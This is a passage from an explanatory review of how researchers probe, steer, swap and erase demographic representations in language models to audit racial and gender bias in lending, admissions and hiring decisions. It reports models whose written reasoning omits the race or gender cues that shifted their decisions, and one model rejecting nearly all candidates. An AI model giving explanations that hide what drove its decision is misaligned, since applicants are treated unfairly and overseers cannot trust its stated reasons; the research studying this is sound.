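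Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked whether their directions could change a model's answers. They asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they steered more strongly along the race direction, the answers shifted from one country to the other, and steering the opposite way reversed the shift. Similar experiments changed guesses about whether the user was called Luna or Max, and whether they lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. Answering these questions is close to guessing the user's demographics, so the results don't imply that the directions also affect loan decisions.

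In a separate experiment, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti stored a first name in GPT-OSS's memory of the user and asked it to recommend a sport. They used five men's and five women's names, with 50 answers for each. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for men's. This behavioural audit used few names, and it cannot show that the gender direction produced the difference, because they did not alter that direction while the model chose a sport. They acknowledge that the links they found between training data, representations and answers are correlational.

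### What a high score leaves open

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how strongly a name activates the representation. Suppose saying "I'm Black" instead of "I'm White" raises the probe's score by 10, while a Black surname instead of a White one raises it by 0.1. If the scores within each group of surnames have a standard deviation of 0.03, the AUC for surnames is still 0.99, even though the surname's effect is a hundredth of the explicit statement's. Reporting the ratio of the two shifts alongside the AUC would show how small the surname's effect is.

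The probe may also respond to something correlated with race. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti balanced class and gender across races, which made it harder for the race probe to rely on what users said about either. But a model's representation of "Black" may overlap with its representations of poverty or unfamiliarity, and a surname could activate only the overlapping part. The choice of surnames makes this harder to rule out, because few common US surnames have a Black majority. Most of the 50 Black surnames must therefore either be rarer or belong mostly to people who are not Black. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe no control for the surnames' frequency or token length.

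A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses the information. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name at the end of a prompt and whether the prompt's writing style had features associated with men or women. A probe could identify the gender of the name with at most 71.7% accuracy, compared with about 98% for the style. Only the style changed the model's answers, so an audit of those answers would have found no effect of the name, even though the model represented the name's gender to some degree.

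These probes may also not carry over to a hiring or lending audit, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti designed them to track the user and ignore everyone else in the conversation. In a mortgage application, the name belongs to a third person. A model could represent the user's race without representing the applicant's, or use a different direction for each, so an auditor needs to test the probe on prompts like those the lender will use.

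Scores also fall when the test is more realistic. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on conversations with real people whose demographics the researchers knew. With all the categories included, the probes reached an F1 score of only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. They beat guessing in some later layers, but not by enough to identify individual users reliably.

A low score like this may mean that the conversations contain little information about the user. Hai and Li calculated how much this matters. Suppose that 30% of the people in each racial group have a name that clearly signals their race, and that everyone else has a neutral name that scores in between. Now pick one Black and one White person at random:

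- Both have telling names in 9% of pairs, and the probe orders them correctly.
- Only one has a telling name in 42% of pairs, and the probe still orders them correctly.
- Neither has a telling name in 49% of pairs, and the probe is right half the time.

The AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.76, even though the model separates the telling names perfectly. In Hai and Li's experiments, where 30% of the sentences contained an explicit marker, the probes scored lower, between 0.67 and 0.73, partly because they had few examples to learn from. A probe that scores 0.98 on selected names would therefore do considerably worse on real applicants, whose names are usually less telling.

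### Why a model may not name the race

Probes separate names almost perfectly, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that models seldom answered "Black" when asked the race of a user with a Black first name. OLMo 2 7B never did, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes detected race from surnames in a smaller model of the same family. Part of the difference may arise because one study used surnames and the other first names. But the results could differ this way even for the same names and model.

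As with Natasha earlier, a name can make "Black" more likely without making it the likeliest answer. Suppose a model assigned these probabilities:

| | Black | White | Unknown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Black name | 25% | 35% | 40% | Unknown |
| Every White name | 5% | 60% | 35% | White |

The probability of "Black" is five times as high for the Black names, so ranking the names by it gives an AUC of 1, even though the model never answers "Black". Without any cue, the Llama and OLMo models in Tonneau and colleagues' study classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually chose "unknown". A name changes the answer only if its effect is strong enough to overcome this default, but a probe can detect even a small shift.

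Models may also decline to classify people by race, whether or not they represent it internally. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) asked Claude Haiku and other models to infer the race of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku classified only half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those, or about 45% of the total. The 89.3% may overstate how well the model can infer race, since it may have answered mainly when the name was easy, and the 45% may understate it, since every refusal counts as a failure. The wording of the question may also matter, since the models in *AgentFairBench* readily named a race when asked what a name suggested.

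Models also differ in whether they mention race when making a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), xAI's Grok referred to the race or ethnicity implied by an applicant's name or background in 23% of its responses. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did, although the ethnicity suggested by the name had a statistically significant effect on their decisions. An auditor who relied on the models' explanations would have found the name's influence only in Grok.

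## Does the representation affect the model's decision?

To learn whether a decision depends on information a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's activations. Tripathy and Buckmann, at the Bank of England, did this for racially distinctive names in a mortgage experiment. The model approved Black and White applicants at almost the same rate, but adding the average difference between Black and White names to its activations, many times over, could reverse nearly every approval of a White-named applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that a model can give fair answers and still have a racial bias relevant to its decisions. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, mainly because the changes were so large.

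### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of loan applications and gave them to Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. Each pair used one of 15 White names and one of 15 Black names. Incomes ranged from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. Gemma approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so it was responding to the finances.

The model approved 27.27% of the applications under White names and 27.13% under Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The margins between approval and denial did not differ significantly either.

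At the last token, the length of the average difference in Gemma's activations between Black and White names grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate layer, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that Gemma amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it before answering.

But the activations also get larger from layer to layer. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it begins to grow in absolute terms, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

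The fall at the end may also be due to rescaling. Models like Gemma rescale the activation just before turning it into an answer, so if the last measurement comes after this step, the racial difference shrinks along with everything else. The cosine similarity between paired activations also dipped slightly in the final layer, but it should have risen if the model had removed a difference between them.

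### Steering the decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model by changing its activations according to

$$\tilde{h}^{l} = h^{l} + d\,\alpha\,\mu^{l}.$$

As before, $h^{l}$ is the activation at layer $l$, $\mu^{l}$ is the average difference between the Black and White names, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The sign $d$ sets the direction of steering, towards the Black names if $d = 1$ and towards the White names if $d = -1$. The experiments used seven strengths from 5 to 40 at every second layer.

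This test used 100 pairs. Without steering, Gemma approved 32 of these applicants under the White name and 31 under the Black name. Steering the 32 approved White-named applications towards the Black names had little effect in the early and late layers. In layers 18 to 24, however, a steering strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials.

One possible explanation is that the direction contains an association between Black names and denial. Another is that any large disturbance makes Gemma more likely to deny. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the results.

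| Applications | Pushed towards | Prediction if the direction favours denial | Prediction if any large push causes denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, White name | Black names | Flip | Flip | Almost all flip |
| Approved, Black name | White names | No flip | Flip | Not clearly stated |
| Denied, White name | Black names | No flip | No flip | Little effect |
| Denied, Black name | White names | Flip | No flip | Little effect |

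The predictions differ only for the Black-named applications. The paper's text describes the denied applications twice, apparently by mistake, and gives no flip rate for the approved ones. Tripathy and Buckmann do say that reversing both the group and the direction has much less effect. If that result includes the approved applications, it is evidence against the idea that any large push causes denial.

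The small effect on denied Black-named applications seems to point the other way, but it could also reflect how far these applications were from approval. Suppose approved applications typically have a margin of 2 and denied ones a margin of −6. A push of 3 in either direction would flip most approvals but few denials. Gemma denied almost three quarters of all applications, many of them presumably by a wide margin. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the asymmetry as a directional bias that a behavioural audit cannot detect, but to establish this they would need to compare applications at similar distances from the approval threshold.

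They repeated the experiment with two other models, both of which also treated the names equally in the behavioural audit. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best in later layers and mostly flipped decisions about Black-named applicants, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. The paper's text does not specify whether the flipped decisions were originally approvals or denials. If steering towards the White names turned denials into approvals, Qwen would share the association suggested by Gemma's results, but if it turned approvals into denials, Qwen's association would be the opposite.

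In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably flip the model's decision. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the answers A and B fell below one half, so the steered model would usually have written something else. A model in this state still gives a decision if all other replies are blocked, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the combined probability. Tripathy and Buckmann also plotted this probability for Gemma.

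### How large is the push?

Because the average difference is about 1% of an activation's size, a strength of 5 adds about 5% and a strength of 40 adds about 40%. An actual change of name corresponds, on average, to a strength of 1 along this direction. To see why, let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and average the part of each difference that lies along $\mu$:

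$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta h_i\cdot\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}=\frac{\mu\cdot\mu}{\|\mu\|}=\|\mu\|.$$

The total difference within a pair may be larger than the average difference $\mu$. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, individual differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. But along $\mu$ itself, a strength of 40 moves the activation forty times as far as changing the name does on average, and even the lowest strength in the experiment moves it five times as far.

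Researchers who want to control a model often use pushes this large. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy weather, tested pushes of 5% to 50% of an activation's size. Larger pushes worked better but made the text less coherent.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied this trade-off with directions that, like $\mu$, are differences between two averages. They proved that even weak steering worsens a simplified model's predictions overall, and observed the same pattern in eleven language models. They also proved that as the strength grows without limit, a model's output stops depending on its prompt.

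In a mortgage test, a model in this extreme state would give every applicant the same letter. If that letter were B, all approvals would become denials and no denials would change, regardless of the applicants' finances. A push of 40% may be far from this extreme, but it would be useful to check whether the steered model still approves applicants with high credit scores more often than those with low ones.

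Even if steering works as intended, it could flip every approval at strength 40 and still have a very small effect at strength 1. For example, if the margins of approved applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each unit of strength lowered them by 0.05, strength 40 would lower every margin by 2 and remove all the approvals. Strength 1 would flip only the approvals with margins below 0.05, or 2.5% of them. With an approval rate of 27%, that is a gap of about 0.7 percentage points, which the audit of 1,500 pairs could not quite rule out.

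The effect may not be proportional to the strength, although the example assumes it is. Small pushes could have almost no effect, and larger ones could have a sudden effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probability of the concept they steered towards usually followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. So we can't infer the effect at strength 1 from the results at strengths of 5 to 40.

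The 32 approved applications behind the main result are enough to show that most approvals flip at strength 40, at least for these names and this prompt, but too few to measure a small effect. If a push flipped 2.5% of approvals, there would be a 44% chance of seeing no flips in 32 independent cases.

The experiment therefore shows that this difference between the names could change Gemma's decisions if amplified, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that deliberate attacks could make Gemma treat the two groups of names unequally. This shows that the model can distinguish the groups, though it may not normally act on the distinction. These results don't settle whether an audit should count such a latent bias against a model.

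### Same-race names as a placebo

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether adding the difference between any two sets of names would change the decisions. They built placebo pairs, in which both names were White or both were Black. The average difference within these pairs was much smaller than between White and Black names, and steering with it flipped far fewer approvals. They conclude that the effect requires names from different racial groups.

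The paper does not describe rescaling the placebo directions to the length of the racial one. Without rescaling, a shorter placebo direction produces a weaker push at the same value of $\alpha$. If it is a quarter as long, for example, its push at strength 40 only equals that of the racial direction at strength 10. It could then flip fewer approvals simply because the push was smaller.

Researchers can separate the effect of a direction's content from the effect of the push's size by giving all directions the same length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this by expressing the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Activations vary considerably in length between layers and models, so a push that is negligible in one layer or model could be overwhelming in another.

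The shorter placebo direction might itself seem to show that Gemma represents race. That depends on how Tripathy and Buckmann drew the names, which they do not explain in detail. Suppose that the model does not represent race at all, and that each name merely shifts the activation in its own random way by a typical distance $s$. The average difference between two fixed sets of 15 names then has a length of about

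$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{15}}\approx 0.37s.$$

Now suppose that the researcher draws both names in each placebo pair at random from a single set of 15. Every name appears about equally often on both sides, so the shifts increasingly cancel as the number of pairs grows. With 1,500 pairs, the length is about

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1500}}\approx 0.037s.$$

The placebo direction would thus be a tenth as long as the "racial" one, even though the model had no representation of race.

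A better comparison would be to shuffle the racial labels. The researcher randomly divides the 30 names into two groups of 15, calculates the difference between the groups' averages, and repeats this many times. If the real racial difference is longer than almost all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to come from quirks of individual names. It could still reflect token length or how common the names are.

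### Moving late differences to an earlier layer

In Gemma's late layers, the difference between the names was longest but steering had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann considered two explanations: the late difference is noise, or it contains relevant information that the model has learned to ignore. To test this, they added the average differences from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 to layer 24, where decisions were sensitive to steering.

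The difference from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. The differences from layers 44 and 46 both flipped more approvals than layer 24's own difference did at the same strength. Tripathy and Buckmann took this as evidence that the late layers contain an amplified racial signal and not just noise.

Here too, the paper describes no rescaling, and the late differences are much longer. Suppose activations at layer 46 are $r$ times as long as those at layer 24. The racial difference is about 1% of the activation at both layers, so the difference from layer 46 is about $r$% as long as an activation at layer 24. At strength 10, the added vector is about $10r$% as long. If $r$ is 5, that is 50%, compared with about 40% for layer 24's own difference at strength 40. The late difference could therefore work better because it is longer, even if it contains no more information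 about race. Comparing it with a random direction of the same length would show whether its content matters.

Steering may also have little effect in the late layers for a reason unrelated to race. By then the model may have computed most of its decision, and few layers remain for a change in the activation to influence it. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from Gemma's instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. The version without this training approved every application, so it offers no useful comparison.

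### A search for racial features

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for a more specific representation of race with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They used autoencoders for four of Gemma's layers, with about 16,000 features each, and estimated how much each feature varied with race after controlling for the applicants' finances and county. None of the features that varied most with race had a recognisable connection to it.

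They suggest that Gemma spreads racial information over many features, or that the dictionaries were too small to isolate it. The difference between the names may instead mostly reflect something other than race.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) provides some support for the idea that the information is spread out. The researchers studied toxic statements and clinical notes in which the cues were mostly explicit labels, languages or countries instead of names. In three open-weight models, they found individual units associated with racial groups, such as one for Chinese surnames and another for words like "African". Changing the activity of selected units altered some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. Failing to find a single racial feature therefore does not show that a model ignores race.

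### Swapping the activations of paired names

A researcher can test whether the representation currently affects decisions by using the activations that two names actually produce. She runs an application with the name Lakisha Washington and saves the last token's activation at, say, layer 24. She then runs the same application with the name Emily Walsh, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. This is called an interchange intervention, and it doesn't require her to choose a steering strength. Repeating it with pairs of names associated with the same race provides a placebo, in which the changes to the activation are also the size that a change of name naturally produces.

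Such a swap can reveal something that the answers conceal. Consider these invented margins for one application:

| | With Emily's activation at layer 24 | With Lakisha's activation at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run as Emily | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rest of the run as Lakisha | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Without intervention, the margin is 1.0 under both names, so a behavioural audit finds no difference. But placing Lakisha's activation in Emily's run lowers the margin to 0.6. The information at this point lowers Lakisha's margin, and something elsewhere in the model compensates for it. If the swap lowered the margin across many applications but not with same-race pairs of names, it would be much better evidence of suppressed bias than steering at strength 40. If the margins did not change, the difference at this point would probably not matter in ordinary use.

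The swap is informative only if some of the computation still comes from Emily's run, so the choice of location matters. Replacing the whole activation at the last token of the final layer reproduces Lakisha's answer, which adds nothing to a behavioural audit.

Tripathy and Buckmann do not report a swap of this kind, but other researchers have swapped activations that carry demographic information. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) replaced activations while OLMo 7B wrote descriptions of patients. Changing one middle layer consistently changed the patient's gender, but changing the patient's race worked only to a degree. These results show that activations of natural size can affect what a model writes about a person, but not that they can affect a loan decision. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes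 Decisions* (2025) is closer to a loan decision because it uses a learned racial subspace to swap the race inferred from applicants' names in admissions and hiring.

### Information that a model does not use

A model may also fail to use demographic information that would improve its answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked Mistral 7B to predict how groups of Americans, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, would answer survey questions. The prompts stated each group's attributes. Robbani then compared the distances between groups in the model's activations with the differences between the groups' real answers.

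The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of up to about 0.63 at the best locations. Predictions from a probe on one small component of the model were 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers were. But replacing the entire description of a group shifted the model's answers by less than 2% of their average error.

Robbani also swapped activations between groups, one layer at a time. The clearest effect was for combinations of race and political ideology, which were among the groups the model represented least accurately. For the most accurately represented combinations, no effect survived correction for multiple testing. Making the swap larger than its natural size backfired instead of strengthening the effect.

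These swaps cover only one model, and changing a single layer could miss information that the model also stores elsewhere. But Mistral 7B was a base model with no instruction training, so a gap between what a model represents and what it uses can arise without any training to suppress bias. This weakens the case for attributing Gemma's results to such training.

### What a swap can get wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to test only the demographic direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In the earlier toy example, the model approved application 2 under both names, with the activations (4, 0) and (4, 4). The difference between them is (0, 4), and the part of it that lies along the demographic direction, (1, 3), is (1.2, 3.6). Adding that part to the White-named activation, (4, 0), gives (5.2, 3.6), which neither name produces. The first number is above the approval limit of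 4.5, so the model denies the application.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is common. Several standard interventions, including those based on average differences, produced activations outside the model's normal range. The deviation is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, giving the expected answer for the wrong reason.

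Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect such cases. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. An altered activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably indicate whether a successful intervention depended on a hidden pathway. In one task, the altered activations that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural ones than the others were.

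The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Of the cases where adding an average difference changed the answer as intended, at most 0.2% appeared to rely on later units operating outside their normal range. However, the tests used strengths only up to 5, and the check missed nearly all the planted pathways whose individual units stayed within their normal range. The result therefore offers little reassurance about steering at strength 40.

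Even swapping complete, natural activations can give two different estimates. In the table of invented margins, replacing Emily's activation with Lakisha's lowers the margin by 0.4 when the rest of the run is Emily's, but by only 0.2 when the rest is Lakisha's. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this kind of difference an interaction effect, because the effect of one part of the model depends on the state of the others. They prove that it tends to be smaller when the two prompts produce similar activations.

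When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, swaps in the two directions gave almost the same ranking of the model's components, with a correlation of 0.996. In a test of gender bias, the correlation was only 0.603. A name audit also changes very little of the prompt, which should limit the interaction, but the gender result suggests researchers should run the swap in both directions and report both effects.

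## Does removing the representation make decisions fairer?

Removing a model's representation of race may make its decisions more equal, and it also tests where the inequality comes from. Suppose a model approves more applicants under White names than under Black names, and the gap closes when a researcher erases a race direction from the activations. The gap must then have depended on that direction, provided that erasing other directions does not also close it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes removal, which tests what happens without a piece of information, from patching, which tests whether that information is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

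To test whether removing the representation makes decisions fairer, researchers first need a prompt under which the model treats the groups differently. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage prompt would not have worked, because Gemma 3 12B approved both groups about equally often.

### Erasing a direction

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The projection $v\cdot u$ measures how far an activation $v$ extends along it. Subtracting that part,

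$$v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u,$$

leaves an activation that no longer extends along $u$ at all.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used such removals to test which properties a model uses. If a model relies on a property for a task, it should perform worse without it. But removing almost anything hurts performance somewhat, so they compared each removal with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also gave the removed property back to the model explicitly. If performance did not recover, they had removed more than the property.

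The experiment used BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly with nothing removed. The table shows three of the six grammatical properties studied.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

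A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information did not worsen BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt performance. The last row shows why the comparison with random directions matters, since BERT's activations have only 768 numbers and removing any 738 directions ruins its performance.

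The large numbers of directions come from the method of removal. In iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), the researcher trains a classifier to predict the property, erases the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier does better than guessing. One round is not enough, because other directions often carry some of the same information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single erasure along the difference between the groups' averages hides a property about as well as many rounds do, and changes the rest of the representation less. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can do better than guessing if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. Their method equalises the averages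 with the smallest possible change. For parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

The theorem connects erasure to the demographic direction of the earlier sections, which is a difference between averages. But it covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model can do more than a linear classifier can. It also covers only averages over everybody. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then had a classifier guess each person's profession. Among people in the same profession, the classifier's accuracy had typically differed between men and women by 0.198. Erasure reduced this to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they trained the classifier afresh on the erased representations, the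 difference rose to 0.158. Men and women had the same average representation overall, but the averages for male and female nurses, for example, could still differ, and the new classifier could use such differences. A company that erases race from a model and then continues to train it runs a similar risk.

### A subspace learned from decisions

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan tested whether removing a model's representation of race made its decisions about invented applicants fairer. In the admissions task, the model reads a name, a university, a grade average and the numbers of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters, and answers yes or no. In the hiring task, it reads a name, a job, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. They used 100 names for each of four groups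 (White, Black, Latino and Asian) and tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They chose prompts under which the models' decisions differed by race, so the size of these differences is weak evidence of how common they are.

Their bias score measures how often the name changes the decision. For each profile of qualifications, they recorded the decision under a name from each of the four groups, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They then multiplied the standard deviation of the four numbers by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split evenly. The bias score is the average over all profiles, so Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions means the decision depended on the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

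Prompting the models to be fair did not help. When Gemma was instructed not to discriminate by race, gender or religion, its bias score in admissions rose to 19.60 and its acceptance rate fell by 25 points. Stronger wording often made Gemma reject nearly everyone and Llama accept nearly everyone, which brings the bias score close to zero but makes the decisions useless.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the effect of the applicant's race. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace from the model's own decisions:

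1. Choose a layer and a token, and start with an arbitrary subspace.
2. Take two applications, a target and a source, with different names and usually different qualifications.
3. Run the target, but replace the part of its activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from the source.
4. Compare the answer with the one the model gives when the source's name really does stand in the target application.
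5. Adjust the subspace so that the two answers agree more often, and repeat with other pairs.

With $P$ as the projection onto the subspace and $P^{\perp}$ as the projection onto everything outside it, step 3 replaces the target's activation $h_t$ with

$$h_t' = P^{\perp}h_t + P\,h_s,$$

where $h_s$ is the source's activation. The share of test pairs on which the two answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. It reached 85% for Gemma in admissions, at the last token of layer 10, and 84% in hiring, at layer 12. An uninformative subspace would score about 50%. For Llama, the accuracy peaked at about 72%.

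Nothing in this procedure refers to race. The subspace is trained to reproduce the effect of exchanging one name for another, whatever causes that effect, so it could also contain the effects of a name's rarity or token length. It is also large, spanning 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations.

To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan either deleted the part of each activation inside the subspace or replaced it with its average over applicants of all groups. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace of the same size and, separately, replaced the whole activation with an average.

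| Gemma 2B | Bias score | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admissions**, unchanged | 13.54 | 49.75% | 62.00% |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.75 | 62.75% | 57.50% |
| Race subspace deleted | 2.60 | 63.75% | 62.25% |
| Random subspace deleted | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole activation averaged | 11.94 | 48.00% | 61.25% |
| **Hiring**, unchanged | 8.55 | 62.00% | 69.50% |
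| Race subspace averaged | 5.31 | 67.50% | 66.00% |
| Race subspace deleted | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Random subspace deleted | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole activation averaged | 29.30 | 37.25% | 33.50% |

Averaging reduced the bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In admissions it also reversed the gap between Black and White applicants, from 12 points in favour of White names to 5 points in favour of Black names. The name still changed the decision for at least 11% of the profiles.

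Deleting a random subspace is a weak control for averaging, which is much gentler because it leaves typical values in place. After the deletion, Gemma rejected everyone, which closes the gap trivially and shows only that the model cannot function with a quarter of its activation missing. A matching control would average a random subspace of 500 dimensions, but Nguyen and Tan do not report that test.

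Replacing the whole activation also replaces the race subspace, yet it left a gap of 13 points in admissions. If each average mixed the four groups, the replacement activation carried no information about the applicant's group. That information must then have reached the answer another way, presumably through later layers that attend to the name or the tokens after it. So the subspace at layer 10 affects the gap but is probably not its only cause.

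### Failures to transfer

A lender would want to find the race subspace once and remove it everywhere. Nguyen and Tan tested whether this works by taking the subspace from admissions and averaging it in other settings.

In hiring, the bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67, while the acceptance rate rose by only 4 points. This is the best reported result, but the random control also reduced the score, to 3.95, and in this case it did so without breaking the model. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with race.

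When the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race and omitted the name, the bias score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole activation reduced it by about as much. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. A subspace found using the bulleted-list prompts reduced the bias score for applications written as sentences from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in the acceptance rate.

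Llama did worse even when the setting stayed the same. In admissions, averaging, which was meant to neutralise race, lowered its bias score from 14.20 to 9.58 but moved the preference from Asian to White applicants. In hiring, the preference also reversed, and the score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. Llama hired 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants before averaging, and 20% of Asian and 85% of White applicants afterwards.

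### Gaps that appear with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) obtained better results with larger models and a simpler edit. They first audited résumé screening. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or White man or woman, then asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results below are averages over the four.

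With a short, generic prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

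When these three models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. Gaps returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everybody. Across all conditions, average gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found gaps in the same direction across 29 models. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity on Meta's page, so that language was not the only cause.

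These prompts are more realistic than a bare résumé but still unlike most hiring. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the prompts include a lot about the company and almost nothing about the job. When a model has few requirements to compare a candidate against, other factors can influence its decision more.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gaps, since neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. For one résumé, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her mostly governmental experience had given her transferable skills. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly governmental and military.

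The researchers also looked for warning signs inside the models. The more race- or gender-related features affected a model's answers under the simple prompt, the larger its gaps seemed to be under realistic prompts. But the researchers tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, so they treat this result only as a lead for further research. The same approach did not reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

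### Affine editing

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used moves every activation to the same neutral point along a demographic direction. Let $u$ be the direction, with length 1, and let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. The edited activation is

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose that the average projection is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so $b = 3$. An activation with a projection of 5 loses 2 units along $u$, and one with a projection of 1 gains 2, so both end at 3. Plain erasure would put both at 0, a value not typical of either group, and later layers may not process it properly. In early trials, plain erasure worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

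Karvonen and Marks found the directions using a separate dataset of invented decisions from Tamkin and colleagues, based on 116 short scenarios about hiring, credit and similar matters. They averaged the activations for each group over all tokens, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by its usual variation. This last step reduced the damage to the Gemma 3 models, but it also means the edit does not make the groups' averages exactly equal, which the LEACE theorem requires, so a new probe might still find some trace of race. They applied the edit for race and gender at every token and every layer.

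Even exactly equal averages do not guarantee that the model treats each applicant equally. In the toy example from the beginning, the demographic direction is (1, 3), and the model approves an application if the first number is below 4.5. The table shows the effect of affine editing along that direction.

| Application | White name, before and after | Black name, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) → (2.7, 3.1) | (3, 3) → (3, 3) |
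| 2 | (4, 0) → (4.8, 2.4) | (4, 4) → (3.6, 2.8) |
| 3 | (6, 2) → (6, 2) | (8, 5) → (6.9, 1.7) |

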